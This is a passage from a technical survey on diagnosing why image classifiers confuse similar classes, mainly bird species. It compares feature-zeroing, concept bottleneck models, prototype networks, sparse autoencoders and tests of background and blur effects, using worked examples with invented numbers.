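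The invented sparrow network with four named features labelled a tree sparrow as a Chipping Sparrow by 10.1 points to 9.4. Setting the response to the eye line to zero takes 2.1 points from the Chipping Sparrow and 0.6 from the tree sparrow, which puts the correct species ahead by 0.8. Setting the response to the crown to zero takes 6.0 points from both, so the Chipping Sparrow still leads by 0.7. The zeroing test therefore shows that the wrong label depended on the eye line, given the values of the other features, and not on the crown.

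If removing the response to the eye line corrects the label, that doesn't show the response was a mistake. Tree sparrows also have a line through the eye, and the real fault may have been the weak response to the breast spot. Doubling that response would also have corrected the label. The test only removes contributions, so it can't detect a field mark that the network missed. The result is even less specific when the wrong class leads by a small margin, because removing any of several features may then be enough to change the label.

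A few more checks would make the 30% figure easier to interpret. Setting the strongest feature to zero presumably also makes some correct labels wrong, and a feature that often did this would be unlikely to be a fault. The errors also come from the network with the sparse layer, which does not always misclassify the same photographs as the original network.

Setting the feature to zero also doesn't show what it responds to. Wong and colleagues checked this for a few features by editing photographs. Annotators had described one feature used for the class "snorkel" as water. When the researchers added water to pictures of other objects, the model with the sparse layer labelled them as snorkels, which supports the annotators' description.

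The sparse layer also helps analyze whole cells of the confusion matrix. Wong and colleagues found that pairs of classes with more shared features were confused more often. Their network confused piers and suspension bridges in 16% of cases in one direction and 24% in the other. The shared features indicate what the network treats as common to both classes, but they can explain why it chose the wrong one only if their weights for the two classes differ. The correlation may also arise simply because classes that look alike share features and are hard to separate even for a good classifier.

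### Five features per species

A list of 20 or 30 unnamed features is still a lot to examine. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) uses 50 features for all of CUB and gives each species exactly five. It uses an unchanged DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels. A small added network converts DINOv2's output for each patch of the photograph into 512 candidate features, which are averaged over the patches to give one value per feature. An optimisation step then selects 50 of the candidates and assigns five to each species, favouring features that occur with the species and differ from one another. Each of the five has a weight of 1, so a species' score is the sum of its five feature values.

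This makes a contrastive explanation very short. Brewer's Blackbird and the Rusty Blackbird share four of their five features, which cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other:

z(Brewer's) − z(Rusty) = f(24) − f(r)

Here f(24) is the one feature that only Brewer's Blackbird uses, and f(r) is the one that only the Rusty Blackbird uses. The map for feature 24 highlights the beak, which birders also use to separate the two species. If the network confused these blackbirds, we would only need to investigate the values of these two features.

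The simplification did not reduce accuracy on CUB. DINO-QPM reached 88.3%, compared with 87.9% for an ordinary linear layer on DINOv2's summary of the whole image. A version that used all 512 patch features reached only 78.1%.

Zimmermann and colleagues examined some of the errors made by DINO-QPM and the 512-feature version, both of which confused the Green Kingfisher with other kingfishers. For the 512-feature version, they had only a single Grad-CAM map, which they found uninformative. For DINO-QPM, they could compare the five features of the correct species with the five of the predicted one, each with its own map. One of the photographs appeared to be mislabeled. It took a person's knowledge of birds to suspect this, as it did with the flycatcher that turned out to be a Yellow Warbler.

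The Least Flycatcher photographs fit less well with the idea that an interpretable model is better. The 512-feature version labelled them correctly, but DINO-QPM confused them with other flycatchers and with *Sayornis*, the genus of the phoebes. Zimmermann and colleagues think that the 512-feature version was right because of cues that can't be traced to the bird, and that DINO-QPM failed because it couldn't use them. If they are right, the correct labels were partly luck, and the 512-feature version might fail on the same birds in another setting, though they didn't test this.

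A heat map that spreads over the background is also weaker evidence for such cues in a transformer than in a convolutional network, because a transformer mixes information between patches when it compares them. Some transformers store information about the whole image in patches of empty background. The DINOv2 version used here has extra "register" tokens that reduce this, but a patch of sky may still contain information about the bird.

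The same mixing affects DINO-QPM's maps, so a feature can have its highest values on the beak and still depend on the rest of the bird. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that their method needs some of this mixing, because accuracy fell with versions of DINO whose patches contained little information about the whole image. With one version it fell only from 88.3% to 86.5%, so the need may not be strong. Their main measure of map quality, the share of the map that falls on the bird, was 95.0% for DINO-QPM. Like Finer-CAM's localisation score, it doesn't measure which part of the bird the map marks, so it can't settle the question either.

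In the flycatcher example, DINO-QPM's five features explain only DINO-QPM's own errors. Someone debugging an existing classifier cannot use them to explain its errors, even if it is built on the same DINOv2 output, because it may fail on different photographs for different reasons.

### Splitting features with a sparse autoencoder

Another difficulty is that one feature may respond to several unrelated patterns. A network can represent more patterns than it has features by giving each pattern its own combination of features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to recover these patterns. It is trained on another network's internal values and converts them into a much longer list in which most entries are zero.

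Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to a classifier of 70 aircraft families that was 92.2% accurate. The classifier divides each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and describes each cell by 768 numbers, x. The autoencoder converts them into 8,192 numbers, z, and then tries to reconstruct x from z:

z = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Training chooses the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

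mean squared error of x̂ + 0.01 × mean of |z|

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second pushes most entries of z to zero. Each entry then serves as a new, sparse feature. The autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 99.8% of the variance in the original values.

Sharma named the sparse features by looking at the 50 image patches that activated each one most. One feature responded mainly to the struts between a biplane's wings, and another to the cabin windows of airliners. None matched a single concept perfectly. A feature for rear landing gear also responded to engines, and all 50 of its strongest patches came from Boeing 737s, so it may represent the 737 as much as landing gear.

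Sharma picked eight features by hand and tested each one both by blurring the part of the photograph where it was strongest and by setting the feature itself to zero.

| Change | Fall in the correct family's logit | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the strongest cell | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a 3 × 3 block around it | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3 × 3 block | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero in the whole grid | 0.098 | 0% |

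The large block matters to the classifier, but the feature accounts for very little of the block's importance. Sharma concludes that the evidence is spread over many features and places. The comparison with random blocks also favors the features, because a block chosen for its landing gear always covers part of the aircraft, while a random one may cover mostly sky.

Wong and colleagues, by contrast, corrected more than a quarter of errors by setting a single feature to zero. Their result doesn't necessarily conflict with Sharma's. They used a layer with few features, started from misclassified images, where the predicted class's lead may be small, and chose the feature with the greatest effect on that lead. Sharma started from photographs in which the feature was strongest, where the classifier was mostly confident.

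The aircraft study did not examine confusions. To explain why a classifier mistook one airliner for another, a researcher would have to rank the sparse features by their effect on the difference between the two classes' scores, and probably set whole groups of them to zero.

### Names that depend on the pictures

The name given to a feature depends on the pictures used to choose it. A labelled collection used for this purpose is called a probe dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of probe dataset matters. They took a network that recognises scenes, such as bedrooms and cornfields, and named 123 of its features with each of two probe datasets. The two names were very different for 60 of the features. One feature was named "pool table" using one dataset and "horse" using the other.

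Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a feature's name from one collection usually scored too low in the other to count as a match. This is evidence against the explanation that the names differ because one feature responds to both pool tables and horses. The results of a second naming method also depended on the collection. This method represents a concept as a direction among the features, and the two collections gave almost unrelated directions for the same concept, with an average similarity below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical. Both directions still predicted the concept well within their own collection.

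They advise choosing probe pictures that resemble the network's training data. CUB meets that condition for a bird classifier, and the 2018 sparrow study used CUB's captions in this way. But matching the training data doesn't separate traits that always occur together, such as a long tail and a black eye line. Pictures in which these traits vary independently would help more, even if no such birds exist.

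### Classifiers that predict attributes first

A designer can choose the names of features before training instead of naming them afterward. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train a network that first predicts a list of attributes from the photograph, then predicts the species from those attributes alone. Unlike the attribute network of Xu and colleagues, it does not also predict the species directly from the photograph.

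Koh and colleagues used 112 yes/no attributes for CUB. The dataset's original labels were inconsistent, so they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the photographs of crows had the label "black wings", all of them got it. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes the same preparation, which also shortens the list from 312 attributes by dropping those present in fewer than ten species.

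Training the two steps separately gave a species error of 24.0%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Training them together lowered the error to 19.9%. The predicted attributes disagreed with the majority-vote labels only about 3% of the time.

Such a model would describe a sparrow error like this, with invented numbers:

| Attribute | Predicted value | Weight for American Tree | Weight for Chipping |
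|---|---|---|---|
| Reddish crown | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Spotted breast | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |
| Plain breast | 0.9 | 0 | 2 |
| Black eye line | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

The tree sparrow scores 2.0 and the Chipping Sparrow 3.9. The table suggests that the model missed the breast spot. Correcting this by setting "spotted breast" to 1 and "plain breast" to 0 changes the scores to 3.8 for the tree sparrow and 2.1 for the Chipping Sparrow, which makes the label correct. Setting only the black eye line to 0 leaves the Chipping Sparrow ahead by 3.6 to 2.0. The wrong label therefore depended on the breast and not on the eye line. If all the attributes had been right and the label still wrong, the fault would lie in the second step or in an attribute missing from the list.

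Koh and colleagues made corrections like these on CUB using the true labels. They corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and only when the part was visible in the photograph. Accuracy rose substantially, though this took several groups of corrections, partly because they chose the groups in random order. Corrections worked best when the two steps had been trained separately.

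In joint training, the second step can push an attribute's value away from what its name describes. Koh and colleagues found this in a model that graded knee X-rays. When training gave the final grade too much priority over the medical signs, replacing the predicted signs with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate.

The gains on CUB are also inflated. Koh and colleagues point out that they depend on an expert who makes no mistakes and on all birds of a species looking alike. Because the true values come from the majority vote, every bird of a species has the same full list of values, and no two species share a list. Each correction therefore reveals information about which species is the right answer.

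Even a successful correction does not explain why the network failed to detect the breast spot. It would fix the label whether the spot was blurred, hidden, or visible but undetected, as would swapping in a region from another photograph.

### Attributes that follow the species

A more serious possibility is that the model never used the breast to predict whether it had a spot. If all tree sparrows have the same 112 labels in training, the easiest way to predict those labels may be to recognise the species and reproduce its list. A model that mistook a tree sparrow for a Chipping Sparrow would then predict a plain breast because of the confusion, even though the plain breast would appear to have caused it.

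Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SUB* with generated pictures of birds that have one attribute changed, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown. A text-to-image model asked for this tends to draw an ordinary Blue Jay, so they generated two pictures at once, one of the jay and one of another bird that the model readily draws with a yellow crown. In the early steps of generation, they averaged the two wherever they were similar, which carried the crown over to the jay, and then let them diverge. They generated 500 candidates for each combination of species and attribute, kept the 50 that a question-answering model rated best, and had people check samples. The final set has 38,400 pictures of 33 species.

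The test checks whether a model detects the new attribute and whether it stops predicting the one that was replaced. The table includes concept embedding models, which represent each attribute with a vector rather than the single number used in a bottleneck model.

| Model | Detected the new attribute | Rejected the replaced attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, species-level labels | 40.8% | 51.6% |
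| Bottleneck, labels for each photograph | 32.8% | 73.6% |
| A separate network for each attribute | 0.4% | 100% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 87.2% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% |

The first bottleneck model correctly predicted 96.7% of the attributes in ordinary CUB photographs. Bader and colleagues show a model that, when given the Blue Jay with the yellow crown, predicted exactly the attributes of a normal Blue Jay.

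A low score for the new attribute doesn't by itself show that a model learned the species. A model that answered "no" to everything would score 0% in that column and 100% in the other, and the separate networks came close to doing so. The second column is better evidence, because the bottleneck model with species-level labels still reported the replaced attribute in 48.4% of the pictures, as one would expect if it recognised the jay and inferred its usual attributes. Some of the failures may also have occurred because the pictures were artificial, although people had little trouble with them.

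CLIP and similar models had the same weakness. The best of them picked the new attribute from the options for a body part 46.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. The models also picked the replaced attribute two to three times as often as expected by chance. This matters for methods such as TEXTER, which rely on CLIP to match phrases with pictures.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found a likely reason. They trained simple classifiers to predict CUB's attributes from the features of a general-purpose network, and compared the results with how well the model they were explaining recognised the species. The median score, adjusted for how common each category is, was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species, where 100% is perfect. Since the attributes were harder to predict than the species, a network probably would not need to learn them first to recognise the species.

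This also weakens the correction test. Suppose the value for "spotted breast" actually measures how much the whole bird resembles a tree sparrow. The second step will have learned to use it as evidence for that species, so raising it by hand may correct the label whatever caused the error. A more demanding test is to paint out the spot in a photograph where it is visible and check that the predicted value falls.

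### Comparing a bird with training photographs

Someone also has to write the labels for attribute lists. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) avoids the need for attribute labels with ProtoPNet, a part-prototype network that learns from species labels only. Its explanations pair patches of the new photograph with patches of training photographs.

The network divides a photograph into a grid of feature vectors, as an ordinary convolutional network does. It also stores a set of prototypes, vectors of the same kind that belong to particular classes. To classify a bird, it takes these steps:

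1. Compute the squared distance between each prototype and every cell of the grid.
2. Keep the closest cell for each prototype and convert the distance into a similarity score, which is high when the distance is small.
3. Multiply the similarity scores by the weights of the final layer and add them up for each class.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of problems with prototype-based networks, describes the three stages of ProtoPNet's training. The first stage trains the convolutional layers and the prototypes with the final layer fixed. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph, so that every prototype has a picture. The third adjusts the weights of the final layer.

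For the tree sparrow, ProtoPNet might show that the bird's head resembled a Chipping Sparrow's head in a training image, and that this match added more points than any match with a tree sparrow. If the closest prototype were a patch of lawn, a reader would see that the classifier was using the background. If the similarity to the tree sparrow's breast prototype were low, a reader could check the photograph to see whether the breast was hidden.

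When a prototype of a bird's head is matched to a head in a new image, the two pictures don't show whether the match came from the crown, the eye line or the lighting. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes an additional method for explaining the prototypes themselves, which suggests that the pictures alone are not clear enough.

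People may also see no similarity at all. According to *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), training rewards the network for correct labels and for having some part of each photograph close to a prototype of its own class and far from the prototypes of other classes. Neither requires two patches to look alike to a person, so the network can use any property that separates the species, including one too subtle to see. Zimmermann and colleagues call the interpretability of prototype models deceptive for this reason.

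The picture may also show the wrong place, because a single grid cell in the last convolutional layer can depend on most of the photograph. A match that appears to compare two heads may compare two whole birds, and the explanation of the confusion would then be only that the birds look alike.

### Tying each concept to its own part

One reply to these objections is to restrict what each concept can depend on. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) built a bottleneck model in which each attribute score comes from a single 33 × 33 pixel patch. A score for "spotted breast" can still come from the wrong patch, but it can't depend on the whole bird, and the researchers can see which patch produced it.

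They first estimated how accurately the attributes alone could identify a species. A classifier given only the human labels for each photograph, without the image, named the right species 37.5% of the time. Bottleneck models with the same 112 attributes often exceed 70%. The 37.5% isn't a firm limit, because the labels are noisy and an image model may pick up real differences that a yes/no label leaves out. But the gap is large enough that the models' scores probably contain other information about the species.

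Saralajew and colleagues measured this information by training a simple classifier to name the species from the attribute scores. The classifier was right 72% of the time when the scores came from a network that could use the whole bird, and 43% of the time when they came from a network limited to 33-pixel patches. The second figure is much closer to the accuracy that the human labels support. Attribute accuracy fell less, from 95.8% to 90.4%. Most of the additional information about the species had therefore come from outside the patch. The two networks also differ in other ways, so patch size may not explain the entire difference.

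Restricting the patch did not make the model use the right one. With species-level labels, the highest score was close to the correct body part for 80% of the head attributes but only 18% of the body attributes. The model often used the head to predict the colour of the breast or wing, because the head identifies the species and the species determines all the labels. Training on labels for each photograph made the results more even, at 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but the figures for the tail and legs were still only 8% and 4%.

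The researchers also blurred the part that an attribute refers to. In the patch-based model, this lowered the attribute's score by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, far more than blurring a random area did. In the concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the score fell by only 0.034, yet the species label changed in 19.4% of cases. That model's attribute scores would have given almost no clue to why those labels changed.

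Other part-level methods combine attributes with prototypes. Saralajew and colleagues describe one, PGCM, that cuts the image into parts and then compares each part with concept prototypes. This should keep a breast attribute tied to the breast. On CUB, however, PGCM skips the cutting and treats the whole photograph as one part, so it doesn't yet answer the objection for birds.

Using information from outside the attribute list isn't always a fault, because no list of 112 attributes covers every difference between 200 species. A model limited to the list would confuse birds that it could otherwise separate. Saralajew and colleagues accept this, and ask only that researchers find out where the extra accuracy comes from before they credit it to the attributes. With labels for each photograph, the patch-based model's scores followed the right parts most evenly, but they were enough to identify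 the species only 25% of the time. Many of its confusions would come from the restrictions on the model and would reveal little about why a more accurate classifier makes its errors.

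## Misleading backgrounds and poor photographs

The scene behind the bird and the quality of the photograph are often suspected of causing confusions, but attribute lists like CUB's don't include them. Researchers can change either one without changing the species, so these causes are easier to test than most. But people disagree about when a background counts as misleading.

### When habitat counts as evidence

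In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) call a visual feature "core" if it is always part of the object and "spurious" if it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it. They first defined a spurious feature as one whose removal would leave the label unchanged, but replaced that definition because crowd workers counted a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog is still recognisable without them.

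Their formal version has three variables: the label L, the core features C and the spurious features S. S is spurious if it adds nothing to what C already reveals about the label:

P(L | C, S) = P(L | C)

Suppose two species look identical, but one lives in marshes and the other in dry fields. The marsh isn't part of the bird, so it is spurious by the verbal definition. But the visible core features are the same for both species, and the marsh still changes the probability of each. The equation therefore does not hold, and the marsh is not spurious by the formal definition. The equation would hold if C included traits that no photograph shows, such as the bird's genes, but a classifier has only the visible ones.

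Other researchers define spurious cues differently. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) requires a spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label, which would exclude the marsh. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined 287 papers and found only 12 that used the statistical meaning, a correlation that isn't causal. More often, researchers objected to a cue because it would not hold in new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), could do harm (80), or was not what a person would use (53).

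Birders also use habitat to identify birds, so the marsh is a cue that humans use, although researchers tend to treat everything behind the object as irrelevant. Non-causal cues can also be reliable. Bell and Wang give the example of bright nights and large tides, which occur together because the moon's phase affects both. The brightness of the night doesn't affect the tide but could still help to predict it.

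For debugging, it is more useful to work out how much a background is worth. For two species A and B, Bayes' rule gives

log [P(B | bird, background) / P(A | bird, background)] = log [P(B | bird) / P(A | bird)] + log [P / P]

where "bird" stands for the bird's visible appearance. The first term on the right is the evidence from the bird, and the second is what the background adds. Suppose that 90% of the photographs of B show a marsh, compared with 10% of those of A. A marsh then adds log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, to B's lead. If the birds are identical and equally common, the first term is zero and the habitat decides. A classifier that uses it will be right 90% of the time, and one that ignores it will be right half the time. But if a clear breast spot puts A ahead by 5, the marsh should only reduce that lead to 2.8.

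A background is misleading when the network gives it more weight than the evidence justifies. If the marsh added 6 to B's lead, it would outweigh the breast spot. Even 2.2 is too much if the classifier moves to a region where both species use marshes equally. The marsh favors neither species there, so a network that still adds 2.2 to B's lead will make errors it didn't make before. Nobody can tell from one photograph and its explanation whether the marsh was good evidence, because that depends on how often each species appears in marshes where people will use the classifier.

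*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds on water, from those that a dataset introduces, such as a signature that appears mainly on photographs of one class. The signature is likely to stop being useful for classification once the photographs come from another source. *Spawrious* (2023) calls a cue harmful when it can by itself make a classifier predict a class that isn't in the picture. That definition would miss many confusions between sparrows, where the classifier already scores two species similarly and a lawn in the background only has to shift the scores slightly to change the prediction.

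### Measuring reliance on the background

The simplest way to test whether a classifier relies on the background is to remove the object. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) ran 35 models on ImageNet-type images with the object missing, and every model named the missing object more often than the 0.1% expected by chance. Backgrounds can carry far more information than that. *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset* (2025) trained models to recognise the behaviour of wild apes from background footage alone. When tested on footage that included the apes, these models reached at least 65% of the score of models trained on the full scenes. Where an ape is filmed is a strong clue to what it is likely to be doing, so some of this reliance is justified.

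Cutting out an animal also leaves a hole in its shape. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) addresses this for models that identify individual jaguars by filling the hole with generated scenery. It then compares the model's retrieval score on those images with its score on the animal alone:

background reliance = score on filled background / score on animal alone

If the hole were not filled in, its outline would still show the animal's pose and the framing of the shot. A sparrow-shaped hole might also show the length of the tail.

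Another approach changes the background but keeps the bird. The Waterbirds dataset contains birds cut out of CUB photographs and pasted onto land or water, and the classifier only has to separate land birds from waterbirds. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes swapping land for water, or the reverse, without changing any pixel of the bird, so any change in the prediction must come from the new background.

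*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) gives results for 1,000 Waterbirds photographs. The paired figures are for the two kinds of bird:

| What the classifier saw | Overall accuracy | Birds on their usual background | Birds on the other background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 84.7% | 97.6% and 98.2% | 70.5% and 77.0% |
| Bird only | 84.1% | 88.7% and 89.3% | 78.1% and 84.1% |
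| Background only | 61.3% | 90.6% and 97.3% | 30.3% and 34.5% |

The background raised accuracy by about 9 points when it matched the bird and lowered it by 7 or 8 when it didn't. These effects nearly cancelled out, so removing the background hardly changed overall accuracy, even though the classifier seemed to use it. The classifier's own preprocessing separated the bird from the background, so some pieces of bird may have remained in the background images.

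These figures describe a model's general behaviour, not a particular error. To connect the background to the tree sparrow's wrong label, someone would have to fill in the area the bird occupies and check whether the model still scores Chipping Sparrow above American Tree Sparrow from the remaining lawn.

### Noise on the brambling

Singla and Feizi wanted to find spurious features without having to guess them in advance. Their method has four steps:

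1. Take a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to resist adversarial changes, like one of Wong and colleagues' networks. For each class, multiply each feature's average value by its weight in the final linear layer, and keep the five features with the highest products.
2. Show each feature to five crowd workers, using the photographs that activate it most, their heat maps, and copies edited to strengthen the feature. If most workers place it on a separate object or in the background, label it spurious. Otherwise label it core.
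3. Take the 65 training photographs of the class that activate the feature most, and add random noise where the feature responds. For a photograph x, noise z and a mask m made from the feature's map, the new image is x + σ(z ∘ m), where σ sets the strength.
4. Run an ordinary network on the noisy photographs and record how far its accuracy falls.

They used noise instead of black patches, which would have been unfamiliar to the network, and kept it weak enough to leave the content visible. The workers examined 1,160 features in 232 classes and judged 160 of them to be spurious.

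The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.6% of the bramblings correctly. With σ at 0.25, noise on a core feature lowered its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while noise on a spurious feature lowered it by 33.8. This makes it look as though the network recognised bramblings mainly by something other than the bird. But the two masks differed, and the same setting put about twice as much noise on the spurious region. Singla and Feizi therefore repeated the test with stronger noise on the core feature, so that the total amounts were about equal:

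| Class | Core feature, same setting | Core feature, equal amount of noise | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brambling | −1.5 | −21.5 | −33.8 |
| House finch | −3.1 | −60.0 | −24.6 |

With equal noise, most of the difference for the brambling disappeared. Of 65 photographs, 22 lost their label when the noise was on the spurious feature and 14 when it was on the core feature. For the house finch, the order reversed, and the core feature mattered more. Singla and Feizi describe the trends at equal noise as similar to the original ones, but the core feature mattered more than the spurious one in four of the eight bird classes they present in detail. The brambling result still suggests that the network used something outside the bird, though much less exclusively than the first comparison implied.

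The brambling and the house finch share this spurious feature. Singla and Feizi use shared features to identify what might make a model confuse two classes, such as tree branches for the junco and the titi, a monkey. But a shared feature need not favour either class, as with the sparrows' reddish crown. The noise test also measures only how many labels became wrong. To explain a confusion, it would have to record whether the model labelled the noisy brambling images as house finches.

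The workers had to decide whether a feature belonged to the object, so they would have called the marsh spurious even if it were the only difference between two species. Bell and Wang similarly object to Singla and Feizi treating flowers as spurious for insects, because nobody has defined what counts as relevant.

### Sorting CLIP's errors

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) started from the classifier's errors rather than from suspected features. They had CLIP classify each photograph by choosing the class name closest to it in the embedding space that images and text share, then traced each wrong answer to a region of the photograph.

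Their method groups image patches with similar representations into clusters. It blocks one cluster at a time, so that the summary of the whole image can't draw on those patches, and measures how far the photograph's similarity to the predicted class name falls. If the similarity is s normally and sₖ without cluster k, the cluster's share of the heat map is

wₖ = (s − sₖ) / Σ (s − sⱼ), summed over all clusters j

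Agarwal and colleagues use a separate model to outline the objects in the foreground. They attribute an error to the foreground if the heat map overlaps mainly with these objects, and to the background otherwise. For each foreground error, they give GPT-4o the names of the true and predicted classes and ask whether the two look alike. If the answer is yes, they count the error as a fine-grained confusion.

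| Share of errors | Background | Fine-grained confusion | Other foreground errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 9.1% | 46.6% | 44.3% |
| CounterAnimals | 6.7% | 60.4% | 32.9% |

CounterAnimals is a collection of animal photographs with an easy set and a hard set, and the hard set is meant to test unusual backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Backgrounds accounted for almost the same share of the errors in both sets, 6.2% and 7.3%, so unusual backgrounds probably don't explain most of the difference. But some correct answers did depend on the background, such as when CLIP recognised a water ouzel by the surrounding water.

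The background's share is probably too low when two classes have similar scores, because each heat map explains only the predicted class's score. Suppose that a tree sparrow's body adds 9.4 points to the scores for both Tree Sparrow and Chipping Sparrow, and that a lawn adds 1.0 point for Chipping Sparrow only. About 90% of the evidence for Chipping Sparrow is on the bird, so this method would attribute the error to the foreground, even though the lawn alone decided the label. A map of the difference between the two scores would put all the weight on the lawn.

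"Fine-grained confusion" is also a looser category than it sounds, because GPT-4o assigns it using the class names but not the photograph. A jaguar mistaken for a cheetah counts whether the picture is sharp or badly blurred. The 46.6% therefore measures how often CLIP confused classes that generally look alike, not how often the resemblance caused the error.

Agarwal and colleagues also built a test set called COVAR, in which an image-editing model puts 1,650 ImageNet photographs of 33 classes on 20 different backgrounds. They then changed the objects in other ways. For one version of CLIP, changing the viewpoint and shrinking the object lowered accuracy by about the same amount but produced different errors:

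| Images | Accuracy | Background's share of errors | Fine-grained share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New backgrounds | 52.2% | 15.6% | 43.7% |
| New backgrounds, different viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 31.3% |
| New backgrounds, smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% | 23.7% |

An unfamiliar viewpoint made objects harder to recognise without making CLIP rely more on the background. When the objects shrank, the share of errors attributed to the background doubled. In one example, CLIP recognised an African elephant on a railway track at its original size but called it a freight car when it was smaller. Some of the increase may come from the measurement, since a small object covers few patches and a coarse heat map can spill over its edges.

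### Lost evidence and false evidence

Shrinking the elephant may have left less evidence for "elephant", and the track may have supplied evidence for a train. Blur, bad light and obstructions can likewise cause errors by removing evidence for the true class or creating evidence for a wrong one. Guo and colleagues give an example of the second, a poor photograph of a Seaside Sparrow that supposedly activated filters for blue.

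With a sharp copy of the photograph, the logits can show which of the two happened. Here are invented values for a tree sparrow:

| Photograph | American Tree | Chipping | Tree minus Chipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 6.0 | 3.0 | +3.0 |
| Blurred, evidence lost | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Blurred, false evidence | 6.0 | 6.5 | −0.5 |

In the second row, blur has hidden the breast spot and the tree sparrow score has dropped sharply. In the third, the spot still adds as much to that score as before, but the blur has produced something that resembles a Chipping Sparrow, perhaps by smearing the plumage into a dark line through the eye. The network predicts Chipping Sparrow by the same margin in both rows. If no other class has an appreciable score, the probabilities are also the same, at 62% for the Chipping Sparrow and 38% for the tree sparrow. Someone who sees only the network's answer and confidence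 can't tell the two cases apart.

Logits need a reference point, because adding the same number to every class's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The third row is the second with 3.5 added to both scores, so the diagnosis depends on the other 198 species. If their logits did not change, the Chipping Sparrow gained evidence. If they all rose by 3.5 as well, the tree sparrow lost evidence relative to the other species. It is safer to subtract the average logit of the other species before comparing the sharp and blurred photographs.

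The two faults also call for different responses. If blur has removed the evidence a network needs, the network should at least become less certain, and a better photograph may be the only fix. If blur has created false evidence, the network has learned to respond to something blur can imitate, and training on blurred photographs might correct that.

### Degrading photographs on purpose

Anderson and colleagues identified poor photographs by eye, which can't show that the poor quality caused the error. A controlled test starts with good photographs and degrades them by a known amount. Yu and colleagues did this with multimodal models that answered multiple-choice questions about aircraft and dog breeds:

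| Photographs | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, unchanged | 94.8% | 85.5% |
| Aircraft, blurred | 87.7% | 80.2% |
| Aircraft, random black and white pixels | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Dogs, unchanged | 96.7% | 93.1% |
| Dogs, grey background | 95.6% | 91.5% |
| Dogs, colour of the dog changed | 90.1% | 83.9% |

Removing the scenery behind the dogs lowered accuracy by less than two points, while changing the colour of the dog lowered it by six to ten. These models seem to identify breeds far more by the coat than by the setting. But a grey background mostly takes evidence away, while a new coat colour removes the old evidence and may also add evidence for another breed. The accuracies don't separate these two effects, so it would help to know whether the models mistook the recoloured dogs for breeds that really have the new colour.

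The loss also depended on the question format Yu and colleagues used. With true/false questions, blurring the aircraft lowered accuracy by 18.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL but only 2.9 for InternVL3. Adding a misleading remark to the prompt for a CUB photograph, for example that the bird seemed to be a Black-footed Albatross, had an even larger effect, reducing Qwen2.5-VL's true/false accuracy from 71.5% to 28.7%. The photographs were unchanged, so this is close to a pure case of false evidence, though the evidence came from the text.

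Blur results are hard to compare between studies. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that "severity 3" can mean quite different amounts of distortion, and that two widely used operations named "Gaussian blur" come from different traditions and don't match. A model that classifies artificially blurred images correctly may still fail on photographs blurred by camera movement or missed focus. For birds, the width of the blur relative to the field mark probably matters most, since a blur that erases a breast spot a few pixels wide can leave the bird's outline intact.

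That may be why results from general image recognition look more encouraging. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) reports ImageNet accuracy above 75% under many kinds of degradation, including motion blur and poor focus. It also reports an experiment that covered the patches receiving the most attention and found that the model did not rely on them alone. A car or a chair usually provides plenty of other evidence, but two sparrows may differ only in a spot and the bill, so a single branch could hide most of the difference.

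When a classifier does worse on a poor photograph, the evidence it needs may still be in the image. *Look at What Matters* (2026) tested this with models that grade diabetic eye disease from images of the retina. It scored them on agreement with the correct grades, where 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.704 on clear images and lost only 0.004 when they were blurred and 0.003 at half resolution. Without the part of the training meant to keep results consistent on degraded images, the losses were 0.081 and 0.082. The degraded images therefore still contained nearly all the information the model needed, but the weaker version failed to use it.

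The result might not apply to birds, because blur may hide a sparrow's field marks more than it hides the signs of eye disease. But the same comparison would still be useful. If training with blurred copies corrects an error on new blurred photographs, those photographs had enough detail to identify the bird, and the error came from the network.

### Explaining an error with a bank of concepts

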